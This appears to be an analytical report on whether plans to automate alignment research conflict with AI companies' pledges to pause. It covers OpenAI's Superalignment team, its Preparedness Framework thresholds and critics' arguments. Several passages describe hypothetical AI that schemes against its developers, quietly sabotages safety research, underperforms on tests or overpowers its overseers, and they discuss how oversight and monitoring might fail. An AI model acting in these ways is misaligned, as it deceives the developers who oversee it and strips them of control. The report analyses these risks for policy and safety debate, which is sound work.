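# Automated alignment research as a reason not to pause when AI begins to automate AI research

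## The argument and the charge of circularity

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do both. In both, they have begun to use AI systems to do the work of researchers and engineers, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. This is AI research automation, whether the research is on alignment or capabilities. If it goes far enough, AI systems will increasingly drive the development of their own successors, a process the field calls recursive self-improvement.

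Several of these companies expect AI to do much of the research that will make more capable AI safe. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research with little or no human help. The companies have also issued pause pledges, public statements that they will slow or stop development under stated conditions. Some policies tie these conditions to a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for a halt or stronger safeguards. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic named two such levels for AI research: the ability to fully automate entry-level research and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The point at which AI can do research is a natural place for a cautious company to stop, but the company's safety plan relies on using such AI.

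OpenAI states the plan most directly. In 2023 it set itself the goal of an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely, and promises to slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Anthropic is more tentative. In its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but they list what would happen to alignment under full self-improvement among the things they are "least certain about". Google DeepMind's published approach uses AI to help oversee other AI, and the company disputes how others have described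 its plan.

### The argument against stopping

The case against a halt draws on statements like these and on the work of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), and the essay that followed it. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve the problem in the time available.
2. AI systems able to do research can supply the missing work.
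3. Somebody has to build those systems first.
4. A company that stops alone loses access to them while its rivals go on.
5. So a company that stops when AI can automate AI research gives up its plan for making AI safe.

Few people in the field would say that human researchers are on track to solve alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". (Superintelligence is AI far more able than any human.) But whether human researchers are too slow depends on how fast AI capabilities advance. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research. In the other, AI that people can use safely improves alignment, the measurement of risk and the ability to hold back. If capabilities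 research gets abundant AI labour while alignment still depends on human labour, he expects AI to outpace people's ability to control it, unless alignment turns out to be fairly easy or developers restrain themselves for a long time. The second exception is a problem for an argument against pausing, because people who are too slow to keep up with a race may still be fast enough if it stops.

In his next essay, Carlsmith argues for using AI labour by describing a "minimum viable product", an idea borrowed from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The product is AI that safely performs every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it, he reasons, is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the product, which would then give them far more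 and far faster labour for the remaining work. Even if they could not succeed on their own, they might still be able to build the product and succeed with its help. But if making such a researcher safe requires most of the full solution, building it first saves very little work, and Carlsmith grants that one can dispute how much easier it is.

One can also accept that human researchers are not up to the job and draw the opposite conclusion. Carlsmith attributes roughly this view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group deeply pessimistic about alignment. On this view, humanity should first enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people work on alignment, which would probably require a long global pause. Its proponents agree with the plan's defenders that there is too little adequate human labour, but disagree that AI can safely make up the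 shortage.

AI must obviously exist before it can help, but the argument also makes the substantive claim that today's AI is not capable enough. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), offers some support for this claim. The field has no satisfactory theory of how AI systems apply what they learned in training to new situations, and he thinks one is unlikely soon "without the help of more powerful AI". He adds that concrete progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Such monitoring became possible only after companies had built models that reason this way. These are good examples, though they were chosen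 by a research chief committed to building stronger models. They make it plausible that stronger models will bring new alignment methods, but they do not establish that there is nothing left to learn from work on existing models.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, states the premise about rivals most plainly. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic wrote, responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), this collective action problem was the company's main justification for rewriting the policy in February 2026. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the textbook version of the problem,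 in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone stopped.

"Lose" is a strong word, at least at first. A company that stops training new models still has its old ones, and its researchers can keep experimenting with them. It gives up newer models and perhaps, after a while, the revenue and staff that come with being at the frontier. How much this hurts depends on how much safety research needs the newest systems.

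The premise is also not an argument against a coordinated slowdown by all leading developers. Anthropic accepts this, writing in June 2026 that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, and that it would expect to slow or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It was not optimistic about verification, since a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a developer that cheated could take the lead. So the premise describes a real obstacle that governments and companies could in principle remove.

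Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that stopping would mean giving up the safety plan. Whether that loss is too great depends on how likely the plan was to succeed and how dangerous it would be to continue, so someone who thinks the plan is hopeless would see no loss in abandoning it.

### Three charges that go by one name

Critics reply that the arrangement is circular. They use that word for at least three different complaints, and answering one does not answer the others.

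Critics object that the plan is circular because it takes a trustworthy AI to make AI trustworthy. Leahy and colleagues called this an "ordering error" in 2024, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes: "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". The helper may not need to be as trustworthy as the superintelligence it helps to align, though the objection would be fatal to the plan if the helper did need to be. Developers could use an AI they do not trust if it had no means of seizing power or if people could check its work.

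Carlsmith, who favours the plan, describes how either condition can fail. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. An AI may be scheming, or secretly working against its developers' aims while appearing to cooperate, and may spoil safety work while doing everything else well. Or an AI capable enough to be really helpful may also be capable enough to overpower the people it works for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that even an AI with no hidden aims might produce convincing but badly wrong assurances of safety, because alignment research involves many hard-to-check tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people may misjudge.

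In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) points out a simpler problem, which is that people do not have enough attention to monitor as many AI researchers as the companies hope to run. If AI does the checking as well, the developers are back to relying on AI that they had hoped they would not need to trust. These problems do not make the plan logically circular, but it may turn out to be circular in practice, and experiments can partly settle how far.

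The complaint about the pledge is different, and it is the one that should be called the circularity objection. A company might promise to halt when AI can automate research and to resume when it has a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. If nobody can put together the safety case without an automated alignment researcher, the halt rules out the only work that could end it. This holds even if the AI would have been perfectly trustworthy, and even if every rival stops on the same day.

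Such a pledge is not strictly contradictory, because the company could keep it by never resuming. But its managers would know from the start that the halt could not end, and outsiders have reason to doubt that a company would begin one on those terms. The objection does not apply if people can make the safety case without much help from AI, which would be slow but is easier to believe when nobody is racing. Nor does it apply if the halt covers only the training of stronger systems, since the company could then use its existing ones for alignment research.

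The complaint about incentives holds even if the argument is not circular. If a company believes that only automated alignment research can make AI safe, a sign of danger that ought to slow it down also gives it a reason to build the automated researcher sooner. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but does not prioritise this "because of the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Yet he also warns against using that need as an excuse for recklessness, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace, and wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety bars. His essay is decent evidence that the incentive affects the people who direct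 research at a leading company, but not that it outweighs their caution.

Campaigners suspect insincerity, which is worse than a bad incentive. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (June 2026), the campaign group ControlAI complains that OpenAI is vague about international coordination but very clear about its goal of an automated AI researcher. The incentive does not depend on insincerity, however, because an entirely sincere safety researcher can feel the same urgency. Carlsmith worries that talk of using AI for safety will give "cover" to people who want to push ahead with dangerous development. He also thinks that anyone who races to the brink while promising to stop at the last second deserves some scepticism.

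### A test with three capability levels

Whether the plan to automate alignment research conflicts with the pledge to pause depends on what comes first as AI grows more capable. This report introduces the following test to sort the cases, and no company uses its letter labels.

- A is the level at which AI becomes useful for the alignment work that developers need.
- T is the level at which the pledge calls for a halt.
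- D is the level at which the system itself becomes dangerous, because it could do catastrophic harm against its developers' wishes and despite their safeguards.

The closest forerunner is Carlsmith's "sweet spot", the zone between A and D above, where AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity. The argument here adds the promise, marked by T. A company can change T by rewriting a policy document, but changing A or D takes more than a decision. Skill in getting good work out of a model can lower A, and better security and monitoring can raise D.

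If A lies below T, the plan and the pledge are compatible. For example, a company might promise to halt once AI can do everything an entry-level researcher does (T), then find that a more limited AI, one that runs and analyses experiments designed by people, gives alignment researchers most of the help they need (A). The company can build the useful AI, stop when it reaches T, and use the halt to get the alignment work done.

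If D lies higher still, the pledge helps the plan. At full speed, AI might move from A to D too quickly for anyone to benefit, and a halt between those points gives researchers more time when AI labour makes that time most productive. Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers with only a limited capacity for restraint should use it there. He is not certain, since earlier pauses might make later ones easier by giving everyone practice. If D instead falls between A and T, developers still have a period of safe and useful AI, but their pledge takes effect only after AI has become dangerous.

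Now suppose A is above T. The company stops at the entry-level researcher as promised, but the alignment work that matters needs a system with the judgement of a senior scientist. The company must either continue to A, breaking or rewriting its pledge, or keep the pledge and leave alignment to people and weaker AI. In this case the circularity objection is right. Continuing would look wise in hindsight if D proved to be well above A, but the company has to decide without knowing where D is.

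The same conflict arises if A and T coincide, unless the pledge forbids only the training of stronger systems. The company could then still use the system that has just become useful. A and T could plausibly coincide, because OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher to double as an automated alignment researcher. That puts A near the level at which AI can automate research in general, which is where many people would want T.

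If D lies below A, the plan fails with or without a pledge. AI that can do the necessary work can also overpower its overseers, so using it safely requires the alignment that developers wanted it to produce. The circularity objection is strongest here. Carlsmith calls this a "no sweet spot" view but does not think it settles the matter, because developers might already have made enough progress on the AI's motives to rely on its good behaviour. However, that progress would have to come from people and weaker systems, and the argument against pausing is based on the claim that their work is inadequate. In this ordering, a pledge is worth having only if T lies below D, and the case for honouring it is then very strong.

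The incentive problem affects T in the test. A company that is approaching T but has not yet reached A has a motive to raise T, or to interpret its own measurements generously and conclude that it has not reached T.

The test simplifies by treating capability as a single scale. Pachocki observes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous by matching enough human abilities, without matching all of them, so a system could reach D through its skill at breaking into computers while its research judgement was still poor. The simplification matters most for A, which is really several levels. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which uses experiments and resembles ordinary science, from conceptual alignment research, which people judge mainly by thinking about it. He expects the empirical kind to be easier to automate because it is easier to evaluate.

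AI may already have passed A for some empirical work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI agents had done better than two human researchers on a problem about weak models supervising stronger ones. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Researchers cannot use a score to decide whether a large and untidy body of evidence amounts to a safety case, and A for that kind of work could be far above any plausible T.

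Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, which is some reason to expect the gap to persist. Much capabilities research has measurable results, so AI may automate it, and thereby reach T, well before it can do the hard-to-check half of alignment. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical researchers can close the gap by testing and improving the methods for evaluating everything else. If they can, a company that stops at T with good empirical researchers has most of what it needs, but otherwise it has many experiments and no reliable way to interpret them.

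Carlsmith suggests that AI might not need to be as capable to help people coordinate as it does to do alignment research. Its possible uses, he says, include negotiation and technology for monitoring compliance. If so, AI that developers already have, or could build without reaching T, might help them verify one another's restraint, and a company that wanted to stop would be less likely to have to stop alone.

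## OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher

The plan to have AI do alignment research took its present form at OpenAI. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, proposed the "minimal viable product" that Carlsmith later borrowed. Leike reasoned that people can solve only a small fraction of all problems, and that solving alignment completely may not be one of them. He therefore set the lower goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. He found it much easier to recognise a promising idea about alignment than to come up with one, so people could ask the AI for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. The field also had more ideas at the time than people to pursue them, and if AI could do the work, a company could get more of it done by buying more computing power.

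Leike acknowledged the main drawback, which was that a system very similar in design to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than alignment. Most of the hours in empirical alignment research go on the same tasks as in any other machine learning research, so by the time AI contributed much to alignment, it would probably be automating the rest of the field too. He thought this automation would happen anyway, as soon as models were good enough, and that work on the alignment version would then make no difference to the overall pace. This is a fair defence of a small research team but a weaker one of OpenAI, one of the few companies building the models that would make the automation possible.

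OpenAI turned the idea into a programme on 5 July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent AI and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would lead a new team that would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to run it and align superintelligence in stages. OpenAI set aside 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for this work, to be used over the four years.

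Leike explained the details that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP. "Secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI could already use or had on order, but not what it might buy later. He believed the commitment was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made. The team had about 20 people and would probably never exceed 100, since most of its growth would come from AI.

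OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to slow or stop anything. It wrote in a footnote that if it could not reach very high confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let it and others "plan appropriately". The plan depended on AI becoming useful for alignment (A) before it became dangerous (D), but it set no level at which development would halt (T). This did not contradict any pledge to halt, because OpenAI had not yet made one.

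### The procedure

Leike wanted to know within two years which techniques would work, to have the automated researcher mostly finished after three, and to spend the final year using it on superintelligence. He expected others to supply a sufficiently capable model. His team had to get that model to do alignment research properly and find out whether it really was.

The team needed a way to train the automated researcher on tasks that people cannot judge well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, fails on such tasks because it rewards whatever looks right to the person giving the feedback. The remedy is *scalable oversight*, in which AI helps people evaluate other AI. In Leike's simplest example, one model writes code and another critiques it. A person who would have missed a bug can usually confirm it once the critique points it out. The person and the critic can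 then supervise a model on harder tasks, and this may produce a better critic. The team also planned to study *generalization*, meaning whether a model that has learned to behave well on problems people can check will also behave well on those they cannot.

Filan worried that this process might produce critiques that merely sound good. Leike proposed measuring this by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and counting how often people found it with and without the AI's help. Researchers would also train the model to tell the flawed answer from the original, and compare its accuracy with how often its written critiques mentioned the flaw. If the model could detect many flaws that its critiques left out, the oversight was not working. An advantage of the test is that nobody has to know the best answer to the original task, only that the altered answer is worse. When Filan asked whether people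 could be sure even of that, Leike conceded that it was not truly "ground truth", though he thought they could become very confident.

The next step was to validate the model, which meant distinguishing an honest automated researcher from a scheming one, whose proposals might give it more power if people adopted them. The team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. It would keep some of these checks out of training, so that training could not select for a model that merely passed them. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to, although Leike said that most of the explanations were not very good.

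The team planned to test the checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. Leike wanted to give these models harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. He would not train one to copy itself out of the company's computers, because it might succeed.

If the researcher passed, OpenAI would run it in very large numbers. Leike wanted it to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. He aimed so high because, if people are the bottleneck and the remaining tasks take them as long as before, automating 90% of the work makes research ten times as fast, 99% a hundred times and 99.9% a thousand times. The automated researcher would start by working on aligning the next version of itself, rather than a superintelligence, and that version would then do the same for its own successor.

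### Would it speed up capabilities more?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, raised the most obvious objection within days of the announcement. He wrote in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that a human-level alignment researcher is "also a human-level AI capabilities researcher". He called OpenAI's commitment real and meaningful, but feared that the project might turn out to be capabilities research in disguise, whatever anyone intended.

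Leike never really denied that the two overlap. In a December 2022 post he repeated that automated machine learning research would "happen anyway", which Mowshowitz took as a reason for deep pessimism. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* (2022) asked why OpenAI's safety staff should spend their time automating machine learning research if others would do it regardless, when they could work on techniques specific to safety.

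In the AXRP interview, Leike divided alignment work into ordinary engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve oversight. He expected the field to automate the engineering without his team's help, so the team would concentrate on the rest. This gave the safety team a sensible job, but it also meant that the team would have to contribute in the vaguest part of the subject, where Leike said experts disagree about what to do next.

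Leike also argued that alignment would gain more than capabilities if AI helped both equally, because far fewer people work on it. This depends on what "equally" means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, capabilities research keeps its tenfold lead. If each field instead gets 1,000 AI researchers as good as human ones, alignment has 1,100 workers and capabilities 2,000, so the lead shrinks to less than double. His argument holds only if AI labor is split roughly equally, as in the second case, which requires a company's managers to give alignment far more computing power than its size would suggest.

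Leike also argued that although an AI that could do alignment research could find ways to train a stronger model, large training runs take months, and alignment researchers could use the existing system in the meantime. This helps a good deal if automated researchers do thousands of years' worth of work every week, as Leike imagined. In the December post he added that progress in AI had come mainly from using more computing power, not from research. By the figures he cited, the computing power that developers used had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly 26-fold every 16 months, while efficiency had only doubled every 16 months. If research contributes so little, automating it should not speed up capabilities very much. Leike did not rely heavily on this argument, since the trend might end or somebody might discover a much better design. Mowshowitz agreed that the argument had value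 and that it had these limits.

Leike's most important answer was that automation would make it easy to change the balance between capabilities and alignment research. A company cannot quickly turn its capabilities researchers into alignment researchers, and many of them would not want to switch. But once AI does most of both jobs, managers can move computer chips to alignment whenever it lags behind. Leike thought it would be much easier to ask for extra resources than to ask colleagues to stop work that excited them. He also expected developers to shift chips this way, because each developer wants its AI to be aligned with that developer.

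Managers can just as easily move chips from alignment to capabilities research, and Mowshowitz doubted that self-interest would stop them. He argued that the first company to build very powerful AI would get the benefits while the rest of the world would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so even a company that cared about its own survival would spend far too little on alignment. Critics on alignment researchers' forums added that extra alignment research does not help if capabilities research, using the same AI, keeps moving faster, so somebody would still have to ask people to stop.

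These critics asked when OpenAI would slow its capabilities research, who would decide, and by what process. They also asked whether the company would just do three times as much of everything if an AI assistant tripled everyone's productivity, and what it would do if a less careful rival were close behind. One of them imagined a well-meaning researcher whose AI assistant doubles the speed of alignment research, and who thinks a slightly larger model would make it ten times as fast. Because all the models so far have been safe, the company builds the larger one, and the same reasoning then applies to the next.

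OpenAI did not answer these questions in its announcement, and Leike did not answer them in the interview. Filan asked what would happen if, after four years, AI was capable enough but the alignment methods were not ready. Leike said that the team would have to tell the public, and that what happened next would depend on the state of the world, including whether "we can get ourselves more time somehow". He acknowledged that this answer was high-level. Mowshowitz had also asked for a more explicit account of what OpenAI would do if it failed. Leike had explained how a company could shift its effort towards alignment, but nobody had said what would oblige OpenAI to do so.

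The interview also contains an early form of the argument against pausing. Leike described a scenario in which a company is fairly sure its new system is safe, but some experts are not. Holding the system back costs a billion dollars a week, and the pressure to release it grows as the experts keep asking for more time. He hoped to avoid this by getting much better at measuring alignment. Filan pointed out that if the company could be using the system for alignment research, holding it back by mistake might also reduce safety. Leike agreed. But they were discussing a system that already exists, and a company can refuse to sell a model while letting its own alignment researchers use it with safeguards. The claim that the company should keep building stronger systems needs a further argument.

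### Could the helper be both safe and useful?

Other early critics doubted that the plan could get started. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes the same ordering problem as Leahy and colleagues, and proposes solving it much as OpenAI does, by starting with a partial solution to alignment and then alternately improving the AI and its alignment. This works only if the automated researcher is easier to align than more general AI.

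Leike offered several reasons to think it would be. The researcher could work on small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and would not need long-term goals. It also would not have to compete in a market. Customers would leave a chatbot that safer training had made noticeably worse, but OpenAI could tolerate an inefficient alignment researcher because the alternative was to hire more people. Researchers could also measure dangerous skills, such as lying consistently or escaping the company's control, and compare them with how useful the model was. Leike called the order in which models acquire useful and dangerous skills an empirical question. That seems right, but it means nobody could promise in 2023 that the useful skills would come first.

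A commenter in the December 2022 discussion distinguished AI that assists alignment researchers from AI that does the research itself. The commenter thought an assistant might be safe, but that raising productivity by perhaps 20% was hardly a plan for solving alignment. AI that could do the research would, in the commenter's view, arrive "so close to the endgame" that people should not count on it. Leike asked in reply how much dangerous goal-directed reasoning an AI would need in order to do 95% or 99% of the work. This is a useful way to reframe the disagreement, but it does not settle it.

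He conceded more on philosophy, which some commenters considered an unavoidable part of alignment. He wrote that philosophical work is often much harder to judge than technical work, and that he could easily imagine a persuasive AI-written manifesto that was very hard to refute. But he expected that people could avoid the worst outcomes without solving many new philosophical problems.

Mowshowitz doubted that checking is easier than doing, even in ordinary science. Leike had cited peer review, where reviewers agree on whether to accept a paper about 77% of the time. Mowshowitz took this to mean that at least one verdict in eight is wrong. He feared that such small errors would accumulate as each AI aligned the next, as they do in a game of telephone.

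Leike told Filan that he put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the team's chance of succeeding within its four years at 15%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with OpenAI's approach but strongly supported its decision to publish a plan. Through their colleague Rob Bensinger, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

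### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing its four-year plan, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company. OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Within ten days, according to Fortune (2024), it had set up a new Safety and Security Committee and disclosed that it was training its next frontier model. Fortune (2024) also reported that several more safety researchers had left by late August, including Collin Burns, who had led the team's work on generalization.

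OpenAI apparently never allocated the promised 20% of computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). The team got far less, through an ordinary budget revised every quarter. Leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, according to reports summarised by Quartz, and one person said OpenAI had never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. The sources are anonymous, but there are several, and their account fits Leike's public complaint.

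If they are right, this counts against Leike's view that resources are easy to ask for. OpenAI had publicly promised his team a specific share of its chips, and the chief scientist co-led the team, but it still could not get them. The team was asking before AI could do much alignment research, and managers might be more generous once extra chips reliably improved safety. But by then the same chips would also speed up capabilities research, so managers would be more tempted to refuse. The episode is weaker evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, because OpenAI disbanded the team before anyone could find out.

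OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher, and Leike took his version of the plan to Anthropic. In 2023 he found GPT-4 "just not very useful" for alignment research. In his later post *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that Anthropic's model Claude now writes almost all of the research code and does most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike was right that engineering would be automated first. He was also right about the competition, since he now writes that recursive self-improvement "has begun" and may leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

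Progress on hard-to-check tasks has been much slower. Leike's team spent a good part of 2025 on oversight methods for them and did not get far, for reasons it does not fully understand. He thinks people can partly work around this, for example by letting models try many experiments and keeping the interesting results. He adds that decisions requiring research judgement take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help enormously. However, that fraction limits the gain, by the arithmetic of his original plan. If it is 5%, and people keep making those decisions at their present speed, alignment research can become at most twenty times as fast.

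## OpenAI's promise to halt and its programme to automate research

OpenAI did not promise to halt anything when it announced its Superalignment team, but it has made such a promise since. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's rulebook for AI that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Version 2, from April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement here means the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI set two thresholds for it:

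- High: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have done in 2024.
- Critical: the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two signs is enough. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

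OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

At the High level, OpenAI lists only stronger security as a response to self-improvement. It treats this level mainly as a warning, because the safety research and security needed at the Critical level take a long time and the company should have made significant progress on them by then. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI says it worries that new capabilities and risks could appear too fast for its oversight to catch them, and that people could lose control of the system.

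### How the halt could end

OpenAI would have to put its new standard into practice before resuming development. Read literally, its promise to halt lasts only until the standard is written, but elsewhere the framework requires the safeguards on a Critical model to reduce the risk sufficiently while the model is still in development.

Whether people could do that without an automated alignment researcher depends on what the safeguards have to achieve. OpenAI lists five kinds of claim that could show a misaligned model will not cause severe harm: the model cannot act autonomously, it lacks the access it would need, it reliably applies human values in new situations, it reliably follows instructions, or people and other AI can catch it and stop it. A superhuman research agent is autonomous almost by definition, and an agent that runs experiments on the company's own computers needs a lot of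 access. OpenAI would probably have to rely on alignment and oversight, which are the problems it wants an automated researcher to help solve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities when it published version 2, so a halt would have begun without a standard to work towards.

OpenAI could also shorten a halt because of what a rival does. If another developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model with critical risk if a rival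 had already released a similar one, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

This clause resembles the premise that a company which stops alone achieves little, but OpenAI justifies it on the grounds that a careless rival raises the danger for everybody, which limits how much OpenAI can reduce the risk by being careful. OpenAI does not claim in the clause that stopping would leave it unable to do safety research. The condition about overall risk could be strict, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

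OpenAI also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence and makes a recommendation. Management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

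Version 2 still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun the rewrite because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor by early December.

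OpenAI is therefore behind its own schedule. In version 2 of the framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company gave its Astra model a Critical rating in cybersecurity on 1 September, the first such rating for any of its models.

### Too late, self-certified and hard to measure

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, contains the most detailed criticism of the Critical threshold. Its main objection is that OpenAI would halt too late. If "several months" means six, and research jumps straight from its 2024 pace to five times that pace and stays there, those six months would bring 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate, which the critic rounds up to three years. By OpenAI's figure of four weeks per generation,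 they would bring six or seven steps as large as the one from o1 to o3. The assumption of a constant pace favours OpenAI, since the critic expects a fivefold speed-up to grow quickly to tenfold or twentyfold.

The critic largely dismisses the leading indicator, arguing that once AI outperforms the best human researchers, too little time remains to act. This seems hasty, because either indicator triggers the halt, and a superhuman researcher should exist before it produces months of rapid progress. If OpenAI recognised such a system promptly, it would stop long before three years' worth of progress had accumulated.

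The critic is more convincing on how hard it would be to tell when OpenAI's conditions for halting had been met. OpenAI doesn't name a test for a superhuman research scientist, define a generation, explain how to tell that two advances are equivalent, or give a number for "several months". The critic considers the pace of efficiency gains in pre-training the best-measured trend, but an estimate of it by the research institute Epoch AI has a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that range differ threefold, so a fivefold speed-up lasting a few months might be hard to tell from measurement error. Many recent advances have also come from later stages of training, where researchers' measurements are worse.

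To show that OpenAI certifies itself, the critic looked at the published tests of GPT-5.5, a model that preceded Astra. Outside groups had tested its biological and cybersecurity abilities, and whether it deliberately underperformed on tests. Nobody outside OpenAI had evaluated self-improvement, so OpenAI, which has an enormous commercial interest in continuing, was the only judge of whether it had to stop. This did not breach the framework, under which OpenAI promises outside evaluation only where it thinks a model warrants it and a suitable evaluator is available.

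The critic proposes instead that OpenAI halt when AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to produce a paper for a leading conference. METR, an evaluation group, already publishes measurements of this kind. An independent body would make the decision. With the length of tasks AI can manage doubling about every three and a half months, the critic guessed in May that AI would reach this level in two years.

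This would be a much clearer line, and AI would probably cross it sooner. Testers would still need enough two-month tasks that they could score reliably, and much of alignment research would not qualify. AI could therefore cross the line by being good at software engineering while remaining poor at judging safety evidence. That might be acceptable for a halt meant to limit the speed of AI progress, but it would make the halt more likely to begin before AI could do the alignment research OpenAI wants from it.

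### From research intern to automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, it announced that it had succeeded by its own measurements. The company defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), such a system would choose its own questions and need less human help to run its experiments.

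OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day in a second report in November. The heaviest users had daily bills of up to $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

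Success rates are a better measure of the agents' results than spending is. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

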